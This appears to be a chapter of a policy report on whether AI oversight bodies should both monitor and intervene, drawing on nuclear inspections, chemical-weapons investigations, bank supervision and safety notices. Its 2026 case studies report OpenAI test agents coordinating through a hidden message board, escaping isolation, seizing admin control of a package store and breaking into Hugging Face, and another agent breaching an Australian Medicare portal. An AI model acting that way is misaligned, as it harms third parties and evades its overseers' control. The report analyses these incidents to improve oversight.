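There is discretion at every step of the process, although the statute makes it sound automatic. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, describes a dispute in 2003 over whether the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, should report Iran for "non-compliance". The United States wanted him to use that word, which seemed to require the Board to send the case to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany were trying to negotiate with Iran and did not want a referral yet. The agency's lawyers told ElBaradei that he could choose whether and when to report, and which word to use. He wrote of "breaches", and the Board at first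 used the same word. His choice helped determine when others would punish Iran, though he had no power to do so himself.

The Board has discretion too. Under the statute it "shall" report non-compliance, but under Iran's agreement it "may" report when the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted. The Board reported Romania and Libya to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and the Council took no action. IAEA members have never agreed on what counts as non-compliance. Findlay counted eight significant cases by 2016, but VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six.

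The statute forbids the Director General and his staff to take instructions from anyone outside the agency. But the Board appoints and controls him, so governments can direct him collectively, though not individually. Findlay thinks the Board and the Security Council, rather than the inspectors, should declare Iran non-compliant. This spares the inspectors responsibility for a decision with political consequences, but it lets the accused country dismiss the verdict as a vote by its enemies. Findlay says support for such findings has steadily declined. One explanation is political division on the Board, and another, he adds, is that the evidence has become more technical and ambiguous.

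### American eavesdropping in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM both searched for weapons and supervised their destruction, so it was not purely a monitor, but only the Council could lift the sanctions on Iraq. Iraq hid a great deal from the inspectors. To find it, UNSCOM needed surveillance equipment and expertise that the UN lacked, so it got them from governments, especially that of the United States.

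This help led to two eavesdropping operations. UNSCOM's leaders knew about the first. In 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried commercial scanners that picked up the coded radio messages of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces, according to Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*. The recordings went to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. UNSCOM wanted to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons, but the forces that hid them also protected Saddam, so the same messages could help a government that wanted to overthrow him. In September 1996 UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, complained to the head of the CIA that UNSCOM had no access to data from three of its own missions, as Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post.

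Ekeus apparently knew nothing of the second operation. In March 1996 UNSCOM began using radio relays to send pictures to Baghdad from its cameras at distant sites. Gellman (1999) later reported that the American technicians who built the relay stations were intelligence operatives, and that they hid antennas inside to intercept the Iraqi army's ordinary communications. These were valuable to American military planners but had little to do with banned weapons. Gellman's sources said the CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman about the operation, but did not tell Ekeus or his successor, Richard Butler. US officials had considered the risk that discovery would discredit arms inspection, and decided that discovery was unlikely.

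The US government confirmed the first operation, but the evidence for the second is weaker. Gellman relied on documents and anonymous officials. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have noticed extra antennas. Butler had publicly denied in January that UNSCOM spied for anyone, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). In private, he reportedly said that if the new claims were true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers".

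The reports came out soon after American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December 1998. According to the media-criticism group FAIR, President Clinton announced the strikes on the basis of a report by Butler that Iraq was obstructing inspections. Press reports summarised by the Arms Control Association claimed that information obtained through UNSCOM had also helped the Americans choose targets. UNSCOM withdrew its staff just before the bombing, and Iraq did not let it resume inspections.

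Formal separation survived, since UNSCOM still answered to the Security Council and no rule allowed the United States to use its equipment for other purposes. Actual separation failed, and perceived separation failed too once newspapers reported what had happened. Iraq had for years accused UNSCOM of spying, which was at least partly true, though the accusation also suited a government with weapons programmes to hide.

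### How UNMOVIC was different

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. Governments had seconded and paid most of UNSCOM's staff. The organisational plan in United Nations (2000) made most of UNMOVIC's staff UN employees. The UN recruited them directly, and its Charter forbids them to seek or receive instructions from any government. In 2002 a British minister told Parliament that UNMOVIC did not have to inform his government when it hired British nationals.

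A small share of Iraq's oil export revenue paid for UNMOVIC, according to the United Nations' *UNMOVIC*. Iraq therefore paid for its own inspectors, but the UN controlled the money and Iraq could not hire or dismiss anyone. The arrangement resembled the improved system in Gujarat, where auditors' fees came from a central fund instead of the plants they audited. UNMOVIC also had a panel of outside experts from different countries that met regularly to advise Blix on major decisions and on his reports to the Security Council.

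These changes addressed UNSCOM's most obvious weakness, which was that many inspectors owed their pay and careers to governments with their own aims. The changes couldn't guarantee that no UN employee was secretly working for a government. They may also have made staffing harder and more expensive, because an inspectorate that won't borrow staff has fewer specialists to choose from and must pay them itself.

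UNMOVIC worked in Iraq for only a few months before the American-led invasion of March 2003 sidelined it (RFE/RL, 2003). Blix had reported unanswered questions but no stockpiles of banned weapons, and American searches after the invasion found none either. UNMOVIC's findings proved more accurate than the intelligence used to justify the war. Its independence made it more believable, but it had no say in whether to invade.

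AI testers could arouse similar suspicions. AISI has recruited from Britain's intelligence agencies, and officials at the American testing centre reportedly answer to the White House's cyber director. A company that lets either body test a model's ability to hack into networks might wonder whether spies will also learn of the weaknesses the model finds. Written limits on who sees the results would help, especially if an outsider could check that the testers respected them. UNSCOM's mandate contained such limits, but Ekeus and Butler seem to have lacked the means to check what the technicians were installing.

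### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. According to the resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully with an investigation into undeclared nuclear material and activities. The agency had concluded that three undeclared sites were part of a structured programme that ended in the early 2000s. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons, a much weaker finding than that Iran had diverted some. The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council.

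Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The agency stopped its inspections and by the end of June had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety (IAEA, 2025). On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. This date comes from what the Iranian news site Tabnak said was the text of a November 2026 IAEA report. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

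In September 2025 Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, and inspectors later visited some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. A spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry told reporters that the new law required the government to decide each request together with the Supreme National Security Council (ABNA, *Grossi*). In November the Board demanded information about Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran responded by cancelling the Cairo agreement (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

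A second war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear sites. In June the Board repeated its finding by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, in IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), but still did not refer Iran to the Security Council. It did so on 9 September, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Britain, France, Germany and the United States, which had proposed the referral, said in a joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), that the inspectors had done their job and the Board should now do its own.

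The referral is unlikely to lead to anything, because Russia and China voted against it and can veto action by the Security Council. After the Board's previous referral, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). A referral can therefore have serious consequences or none, depending on relations among the Council's permanent members.

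Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said the September resolution had ruined confidence in the agency's "independence, impartiality, and credibility", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). The deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, complained that Iran's enemies had disrupted inspections by attacking its facilities, then used the disruption as a pretext for the resolution. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) reported that Iran also accused the agency of "politically influenced reporting".

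Gharibabadi's complaint has some merit for the bombed sites, which may well be dangerous to enter, but it doesn't explain the original finding, which concerned other sites and came before the strikes. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September 2026 that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests that Iran was also refusing access to gain leverage in negotiations.

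The charge of bias fits the Board better than the inspectors. In December 2015 the agency reported no sign that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons after 2009, and the Board closed the matter, as Iran had long demanded. Inspectors determined to condemn Iran would probably not have written that report. But one of the governments that proposed the 2026 referral and helped decide it was at war with Iran at the time, a conflict of interest that would disqualify a juror.

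The IAEA has remained formally separate from the countries that attacked Iran. No public evidence shows that its inspectors helped to plan the strikes, so there is no good reason to think the separation failed in practice, although UNSCOM's leaders could have said the same about their own organisation in 1997. Iran's government no longer sees the agency as separate, but it is harder to tell how far others share that view. Support on the Board grew slightly between June and September 2026, but governments vote for many reasons besides trust in inspectors.

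### When others use the findings to justify force

The first Israeli bombs fell a day after the Board's finding. An air campaign takes longer than that to prepare, so Israel must have been ready to attack before the vote. The finding may have influenced the timing or made the attack easier to justify. The connection was much clearer in 1998, because the president who ordered the bombing cited the chief inspector's report.

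An inspectorate cannot control what others do with a true finding. It could withhold the finding when an attack seems likely, but then it would be adjusting its reports to influence events, as its critics accuse it of doing. It can at least distinguish clearly between what it has found and what it has been unable to check, because a government that wants to attack will be tempted to treat any gaps in its checks as proof of guilt.

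The inspected state also has to worry about who receives its information. According to Tabnak, the Board asked Grossi in November 2025 to report on Iran's enriched uranium, including where Iran was keeping it. His reports go to the Board and the Security Council. The United States, which had bombed three Iranian nuclear sites that June, sits on both. Iran's safeguards agreement limits what the agency can tell the Board to what it needs for its work, but that offers little protection if the Board asks for the locations. An Iranian official who trusted every inspector could still see good reason to withhold them.

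Iran had been withholding information for six years before the strikes of June 2025, so fear of being bombed cannot explain all of its behaviour. To the extent that fear does explain it, Iran's position resembles that of an engineer who keeps quiet because an AI testing institute passes everything she says to a regulator.

By November 2026 the agency had lost track of Iran's uranium, which it had estimated before the strikes at about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* that inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other site, and that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some nuclear material. Gharibabadi said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been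 met, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The use of force therefore deprived the inspectors of much of the access that made them useful, whether or not it set back Iran's nuclear programme.

A country under attack probably won't believe that the monitor is separate from those who act on its findings, but other countries can. They have more reason to believe it if the monitor has sometimes reached conclusions that powerful governments disliked, as UNMOVIC did in 2003. It would also help if inspectors gave the deciding body their conclusions without details that could be used to choose targets. An international AI inspectorate, which some people have proposed, would need a similar rule if it kept records of where countries house their most powerful computers.

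### Naming those responsible for chemical attacks

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has let inspectors make some of the judgments that governments used to make. During the Syrian civil war, its fact-finding mission could report that someone had used chlorine or sarin, but not who. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN and OPCW team to identify the attackers. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. Russia, Syria's ally, criticised the team's methods and vetoed its renewal, and the team closed in late 2017.

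In June 2018 the OPCW's member states voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Britain led the campaign for the change. Supporters argued that attackers would feel free to continue if nobody could name them, and that the OPCW already had the necessary expertise. They also thought one country's veto should not prevent the world from learning who was responsible.

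Russia replied that the OPCW was a technical body and that the chemical weapons treaty gave it no authority to assign blame. It argued that only the Security Council could do that, and that giving the OPCW this power would require amending the treaty rather than a majority vote of members. Russia also warned that the change would make the organisation political.

The 2018 decision allowed OPCW investigators to judge who had carried out an attack as well as collect evidence about it. It kept monitoring and intervention formally separate, because naming an attacker does not change what the attacker is allowed to do. In 2020 the OPCW's new team concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The following year the member states, not the investigators, suspended Syria's voting rights in the organisation.

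Russia had a point about politics, since a government has much more reason to attack investigators' honesty once they name it. Syria and Russia both rejected the team's conclusions, so perceived separation failed for them. Russia also cited leaked documents in which OPCW staff questioned an earlier investigation, into the 2018 attack on Douma, but the organisation stood by its findings. The leaks show that its experts disagreed, but they are much weaker evidence that actual separation failed than the hidden antennas in Iraq are.

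Barring the inspectors from naming those responsible had also failed to keep their work out of a war. In April 2018, two months before the vote, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites in response to the Douma attack, before the OPCW's inspectors had reported whether chemical weapons had been used there.

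## The time from finding to action

Governments did not wait for the inspectors in Syria, but the usual complaint about oversight is that somebody knew about a danger for weeks before anybody dealt with it. A body that both monitors AI and can intervene avoids the handover from monitor to regulator, but this saves time only if the handover causes the delay. Delays can also occur because nobody notices the danger for weeks, or because people who know about it and could stop it hesitate.

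### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI meant to keep the AI agents in the test away from the internet and from each other, but they got out through a store of software packages they were allowed to use and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

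| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training runs used the store to leave each other messages and reach the internet | A team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to ExploitGym agents and their message board, but the staff on call advised that the test need not stop | OpenAI's responders |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the store, and took it offline | OpenAI's responders |
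| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests with a rebuilt store | OpenAI |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, but not who was responsible |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to start shutting the tests down | OpenAI, but not the link to Hugging Face |
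| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |

Throughout this period only OpenAI could switch the agents off, but Hugging Face could defend its own systems. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

The best chance to prevent the attack came on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The staff who investigated the alert worked for the company running the test, so they lost no time handing the case to another organisation. They found the message board but let the run continue. Stopping that run would not by itself have prevented the attack, which came from tests that started on 8 July, but it might have prompted a closer look at what the agents were doing. OpenAI did not explain the staff's advice in its report, though it conceded that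 some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Stopping the run would have delayed the company's research, but there is no evidence that this swayed the staff, who may have underestimated the agents.

Information also got lost inside the company. One team had seen agents using a message board in May, and responders saw it again in June. But the leaders of incident response did not grasp its significance in early July, when agents overloaded the store and it stopped working. OpenAI closed the holes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again just after midnight that night.

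Once staff recognised a serious problem, they moved quickly. The alert of 19 July came at 12:03 Universal Time, and they began stopping the tests at 17:37. The wider shutdown took longer. OpenAI reported that it had ended all work with that family of research models by 23 July, and on 25 July had stopped training and running the main model involved and others derived from it. It then found one more version of the model and shut that down on 29 July.

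An outside regulator with all the powers of the EU AI Office would probably not have acted faster, because it would have had nothing to act on. Even Hugging Face, which reported the intrusion to law enforcement, did not know whose agent had attacked it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A duty to report any AI system that takes control of its developer's infrastructure would have alerted a monitor on 5 July, six days before the break-in. The power to intervene might then have mattered, because a monitor with no stake in the tests could have made OpenAI show that they were safe to resume. But OpenAI had already fixed the known vulnerabilities, so the monitor might well have agreed to the restart.

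OpenAI was in effect a combined body overseeing itself. Because it had both the information and the means to stop, it could respond within hours on 19 July, but nobody outside the company could challenge its mistake on 27 June. It also controlled what everyone else learned. In late July its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and the company promised a technical report after its review.

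That report came out on 26 August, along with an independent one, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) based it on six days at OpenAI. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

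However, OpenAI had asked the outside investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. Their scope excluded the staff's decision of 27 June, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also redact anything non-public, although Wijk and colleagues wrote that, apart from the cases they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigators could therefore check how the agents had behaved, but not how well the company had supervised them. METR has since argued that independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and have access to training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

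OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity that triggers a severe alert if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the test continued unless someone decided to stop it. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate knowing what to look for.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

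About three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending in an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it found a way into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read some non-public files, but neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that it had seen patients' records.

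Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the break-in happened on 18 June, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, puts it between 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. On that timeline, the government took the portal offline 88 days later.

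| Period (Australian dates) | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 | OpenAI, then Services Australia |

OpenAI found the break-in while searching back through what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, so it may have known slightly earlier. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed its delay in telling anyone to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, since a false report would have wasted the government's time. But Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, confirmed the flaw within five days of receiving the email, and two of those days were a weekend.

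OpenAI sent its warning at 2:42 a.m. to a mailbox for tips from the public. Staff noticed it about 36 hours later, during a daily check. On 15 September, Services Australia confirmed the flaw, informed the country's signals intelligence agency at 5:26 p.m. and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. The official with the power to act had little trouble deciding once he and his colleagues understood the problem.

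Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September, the same day as the prime minister's office. When an adviser to the minister asked whether Services Australia had involved the institute, the agency's security chief said it had not. Even with the power to stop AI systems, the institute could not have acted before 19 September, because nobody had told it about the incident.

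A combined body would have saved at most part of the last five days. Shortening the 29 days before that would require a deadline for reporting and an address where somebody reads the reports at once. The 54 days before those are harder to shorten, because OpenAI itself apparently didn't know what its agent had done. The company would have needed to search its records as it went along, or let somebody else search them.

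OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of suspecting a connection, but it took 29 days to tell Australia. The attack on Hugging Face was more serious, and Hugging Face had already announced it. Someone suspicious of OpenAI could say that it acted faster because outsiders were already investigating, though two incidents cannot establish that. The Australian government's security chief planned to seek OpenAI's agreement that neither would reveal the breach without the other's consent, so a monitor inside government might also have delayed telling the public.

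### A combined body that was slow

The US Federal Reserve could examine Silicon Valley Bank, rate it and take enforcement action against it. Most of the bank's deposits came from venture-backed companies and exceeded the deposit insurance limit, so customers had a reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. They did so on 9 and 10 March 2023, and the bank failed.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of its review of its own conduct, describes what examiners had already found at Silicon Valley Bank. On 2 November 2021 they sent the bank six findings about how it would raise cash in a crisis. They considered lowering its rating, but officials in Washington let them postpone the decision so that they could gather more support for it. On 31 May 2022 they reported that the bank's board, risk management and internal audit were inadequate.

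The examiners lowered the bank's ratings on 17 August 2022, more than nine months after the first of these findings. Their letter, the Federal Reserve's *SVBFG and SVB 2021 Supervisory Ratings Letter* (2023), said that an informal, confidential enforcement agreement would follow "shortly". In November another letter, the Federal Reserve's *2022 CAMELS Exam* (2022), postponed the next ratings until early 2023. The agreement was still a draft when the bank closed, 205 days after the August letter. The Fed later published the draft in its *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials* (2023).

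Nobody had to pass the findings to another organisation, although the San Francisco examiners had to reach agreement with officials in Washington, and a California regulator was to join the enforcement agreement. The review gives several other causes of delay. Supervisors had rated the bank satisfactory in May 2021, and the more experienced team that took over was reluctant to reverse that rating within seven months without doing more work. The bank's profits looked strong, and supervisors gave it credit for progress when it still fell far short of their requirements.

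Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. According to the Federal Reserve, staff warned the bank in 2021 of an enforcement agreement about its information technology, then dropped it because they did not expect policymakers to pursue it. By the end of 2022 the bank had 31 open supervisory findings. Managers who received that many findings and saw few consequences might reasonably have concluded that they could delay addressing the next one.

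The reluctance to reverse a recent rating, even after a new team had taken over, supports the suspicion that a body becomes slower to condemn something it has approved. But wanting more evidence before contradicting colleagues is also good practice, and an examiner in a separate body could have been just as reluctant to contradict his own earlier report.

Part of the problem was that when supervisors lowered the bank's ratings in August 2022, they had not yet recognised how much rising interest rates could hurt it. They agreed at the time that its safety did not appear threatened. Faster enforcement of their existing findings might therefore not have saved it.

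The Federal Reserve was reviewing its own supervision. Michael Barr, who led the review, had an interest in blaming policies that predated his arrival, but he also criticised the supervisors, writing in his covering letter (Federal Reserve, 2023) that they "failed to take forceful enough action". The central bank's inspector general agreed in *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) that supervisors had identified weaknesses long before they lowered the bank's ratings. This record suggests that an AI regulator should set a deadline for each serious finding, by which it must either act or explain in writing why it has not.

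### Stopping first and reviewing afterwards

A British safety inspector who thinks an activity carries a risk of serious personal injury can ban it on the spot by serving a prohibition notice, which applies until the employer removes the danger. For less urgent breaches, the inspector can serve an improvement notice, which gives the employer time to comply. The employer can appeal against either notice to an employment tribunal.

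Under *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 24* (1974), an appeal suspends an improvement notice until the tribunal decides, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal orders otherwise. An employer can therefore delay action on less urgent dangers by appealing, while workers usually stay protected from urgent ones during the appeal.

American mine inspectors have a similar power under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977. An inspector who finds an imminent danger must order everyone out of the affected area except the people needed to deal with it. The operator can ask an independent review commission to cancel the order, but neither the commission nor a court can suspend it in the meantime. Inspectors can also order people out when an operator has not corrected a violation in time. The commission can grant temporary relief from those orders, so the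 American system also gives the operator more protection when the danger is less urgent.

Both countries give the inspector the power to monitor and to stop, and have somebody else review the decision. This speeds up the stop without making the inspector the final judge of whether it was right. The review can be very slow. On 13 December 2012 an inspector served a prohibition notice on Rotary Yorkshire, a subcontractor on a building site in Leeds, because the company could not prove that some electrical conductors were dead. A test the next day showed that they were dead. The dispute over the notice reached the High Court in July 2014 (Collins, 2014, *Rotary Yorkshire Ltd v Hague (HM's Health & Safety Inspectors)*) and the Court of Appeal in 2015, according to WorkNest's *Appealing against an enforcement notice*.

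The High Court judge accepted that a notice on the public enforcement database could make a company lose business. SHP, a safety magazine, reports that he thought the inspector could have used a different power and ordered the company to leave the area undisturbed until someone tested it. That stop would have lasted about a day and left little to argue about. An AI tester who suspects that a simulated network was too easy to break into may likewise need only enough time to run the test again.

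Another case established what evidence a tribunal can use. According to the UK Supreme Court, inspectors judged that corrosion had made the stairways to the helicopter deck of a Chevron offshore installation unsafe, and one of them served a prohibition notice. A tribunal overturned it. Moorepay's *Supreme Court Ruling Opens up Scope for H&S Appeals* explains that in February 2018 the court allowed tribunals to consider evidence the inspector did not have when he served the notice. An inspector can therefore act sensibly on what he sees and still have his notice cancelled because of a later test. This is a good rule for AI too, because the first evidence of a danger will often be incomplete, and a tester who expects every reversal to count as misconduct will hesitate to act.

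However, the review can make companies less candid. Shiva, which received two prohibition notices in February 2019, appealed, then asked for a postponement to avoid revealing its defence before a possible criminal case. The tribunal refused, and a higher court agreed that the public interest favoured deciding the appeal first, according to DWF's *Appeals against prohibition notices*. Farrar's Building, a barristers' chambers, notes that a company appealing against a notice does not have to prove that the notice was wrong. That gives some protection, but an AI developer might still withhold internal records that could get a halt lifted if the same records could later lead to a fine.

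AI testers would also find it harder to judge danger than an inspector looking at a rusty staircase, and a mistaken halt could cost much more. Mondaq (2026) reports that members of the House of Lords proposed letting a minister order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres that posed a catastrophic risk, but that the British government rejected the idea, saying that Britain could not "simply turn AI off". Even under that proposal, AISI would have had to persuade a minister before anything stopped.

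### Recommending a halt

Clinical trials often rely on monitors who can only recommend a halt. In many large trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the new drug, and the sponsor avoids looking at the results by treatment group to avoid the temptation to interfere. A data monitoring committee of independent experts reviews those results while the trial is running. If patients on the drug are dying more often, or are doing so much better that it would be wrong to withhold it from the others, the committee can recommend stopping the trial, but the sponsor normally makes the decision.

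This can work quickly because the committee and the sponsor have usually agreed in advance on what results would justify stopping the trial. That settles much of the argument before either knows which side the results will favour. The committee also sees evidence that the sponsor has not seen, so the sponsor has little basis for overruling it. A sponsor that ignored a warning about patients' safety would have to answer to ethics committees and drug regulators, which can stop the trial themselves. As with American transport safety recommendations, other bodies' powers make the advice harder to ignore.

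An AI developer usually knows more about its model than any outside tester, so it can nearly always find grounds to dispute a recommendation. Agreeing in advance which test results require a pause would remove some of those grounds. It would not help with dangers nobody had thought to test for, probably including the message board at OpenAI.

### When a second decision is worth the wait

A simple calculation can show when it is worth waiting for a second body to confirm an alarm. In this invented example, a monitor raises an alarm about an AI system, and the alarm has probability p of being true. Stopping the system because of a false alarm does harm C. If the alarm is true, the system does harm H each day it keeps running. The second body can review the alarm in d days, and it recognises a share r of false alarms.

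Without a review, the monitor stops the system at once. With a review, the system keeps running while the second body decides. The review saves r·C whenever the alarm is false, which is worth (1−p)·r·C on average. Waiting costs H·d whenever the alarm is true, or p·H·d on average. The second decision is therefore worth its delay if

(1−p)·r·C > p·H·d.

Suppose the alarm has a 30 per cent chance of being true, the reviewer catches half of false alarms, and a wrongful stop costs £40 million. The left side is then 0.7 × 0.5 × £40 million, or £14 million. If a true alarm means £2 million of harm a day, waiting costs £0.6 million a day on average, and the review is worthwhile if it takes less than about 23 days. If the harm is £50 million a day, waiting costs £15 million a day on average, and the review has to take less than one day. The table shows how this limit, in days, changes with the alarm's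 reliability.

| Chance that the alarm is true | Daily harm £2m | Daily harm £10m | Daily harm £50m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 18 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 23 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 60% | 6.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Better tests therefore weaken the case for a second decision, because they leave fewer false alarms for it to catch. The case is also weaker when stopping costs little. If halting a single test run costs £100,000, a review is worth waiting for only if it takes less than about 84 minutes, even at the lowest daily harm in the table and with a 30 per cent chance that the alarm is true. By this calculation, OpenAI's new 30-minute rule is reasonable, although its actual costs are unknown.

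The formula assumes that the reviewer never dismisses a true alarm. If it dismisses one in twenty, and each mistake causes a further £200 million of harm, the expected cost of the review rises by 0.3 × 0.05 × £200 million, or £3 million. At a daily harm of £2 million, this reduces the longest worthwhile delay from 23 days to about 18. If the reviewer dismisses true alarms often enough, no delay is worthwhile.

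Harm also rarely builds at a steady rate. After the alert on 27 June, nearly two weeks passed before any agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Agents then needed less than 13 hours to get administrative access to several groups of the company's computers. A week-long review would have been fast enough after the June alert, but a one-day review starting on 11 July would have been too slow.

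The power to order a temporary stop changes the calculation because the system does no harm during the review. Suppose the review takes ten days and a mistaken halt costs the company £1 million a day, up to the full £40 million if nobody lifts it. The other figures stay the same. The alarm has a 30 per cent chance of being true, and the reviewer catches half of false alarms and never dismisses a true one. The average cost of each choice, in millions of pounds, is as follows.

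| | Daily harm £0.5m | Daily harm £2m | Daily harm £50m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once, with no review | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Keep running until the review is over | 15.5 | 20 | 164 |
| Stop temporarily, then review | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

The temporary stop is the best choice here unless the daily harm is below about £1.2 million. That threshold does not depend on how long the review takes, because each extra day raises the cost of a mistaken halt and the harm from waiting in the same proportion. The length of the review still matters because a 40-day halt would cost as much as a permanent stop.

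A company that missed a product launch because of a halt might lose most of the money on the first day. If a halt cost £30 million immediately and the other £10 million gradually, the average cost of a temporary stop would rise from £17.5 million to about £25.4 million. Keeping the system running until the review ended would then be cheaper than stopping it if the harm were £2 million a day, but not if it were £50 million. A monitor could avoid much of this cost by testing before the company announced a launch date.

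The power to halt a system for only ten days might also lead a tester to act on weaker evidence, since someone else will correct her mistakes. If only one alarm in ten were correct, the temporary stop would be better than waiting only if the daily harm exceeded £4.5 million. And if the reviewer confirmed every halt automatically, the temporary stop would cost as much as an immediate stop with no review.

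## Proposals for combined and separate AI oversight bodies

Two parliamentary committees called for new British AI laws in the autumn of 2026 but proposed different bodies to enforce them. In September, a committee on human rights asked for a single organisation that would monitor AI's harms and impose sanctions. In November, a committee on business and science asked for a regulator separate from AISI, with AISI continuing to do the testing. American legislators have mostly tried licensing private organisations to do the monitoring, which leaves open who should act on their findings.

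### Testing before release, enforcement afterwards

Both committees were criticising an arrangement that the government had defended in February, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave evidence to MPs and peers (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Baroness Chakrabarti asked him which British regulators could block an AI system because of risks found before its release. His one example was a 2025 data law that sets conditions for automated decisions. He said that in most other areas regulators check whether a company has obeyed the law after its product is released.

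Chakrabarti pointed out that medicines need approval before sale. Narayan answered that AI was more like the internet than a medicine, and that Britain also had AISI, which could assess models before release and help developers reduce the risks. He thought this combination "an appropriate starting position".

Britain already separates monitoring from intervention, both between organisations and in time. AISI may see a danger before release, but regulators can usually act only afterwards, when people may already have been harmed. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone may have copied it and no regulator can recall it. Narayan said that AISI coordinates with Ofcom, the communications regulator, which helps Ofcom understand a risk early but doesn't let it stop a release.

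### A regulator beside AISI

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in this arrangement. It says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that there will be action "when public and company safety assessments differ".

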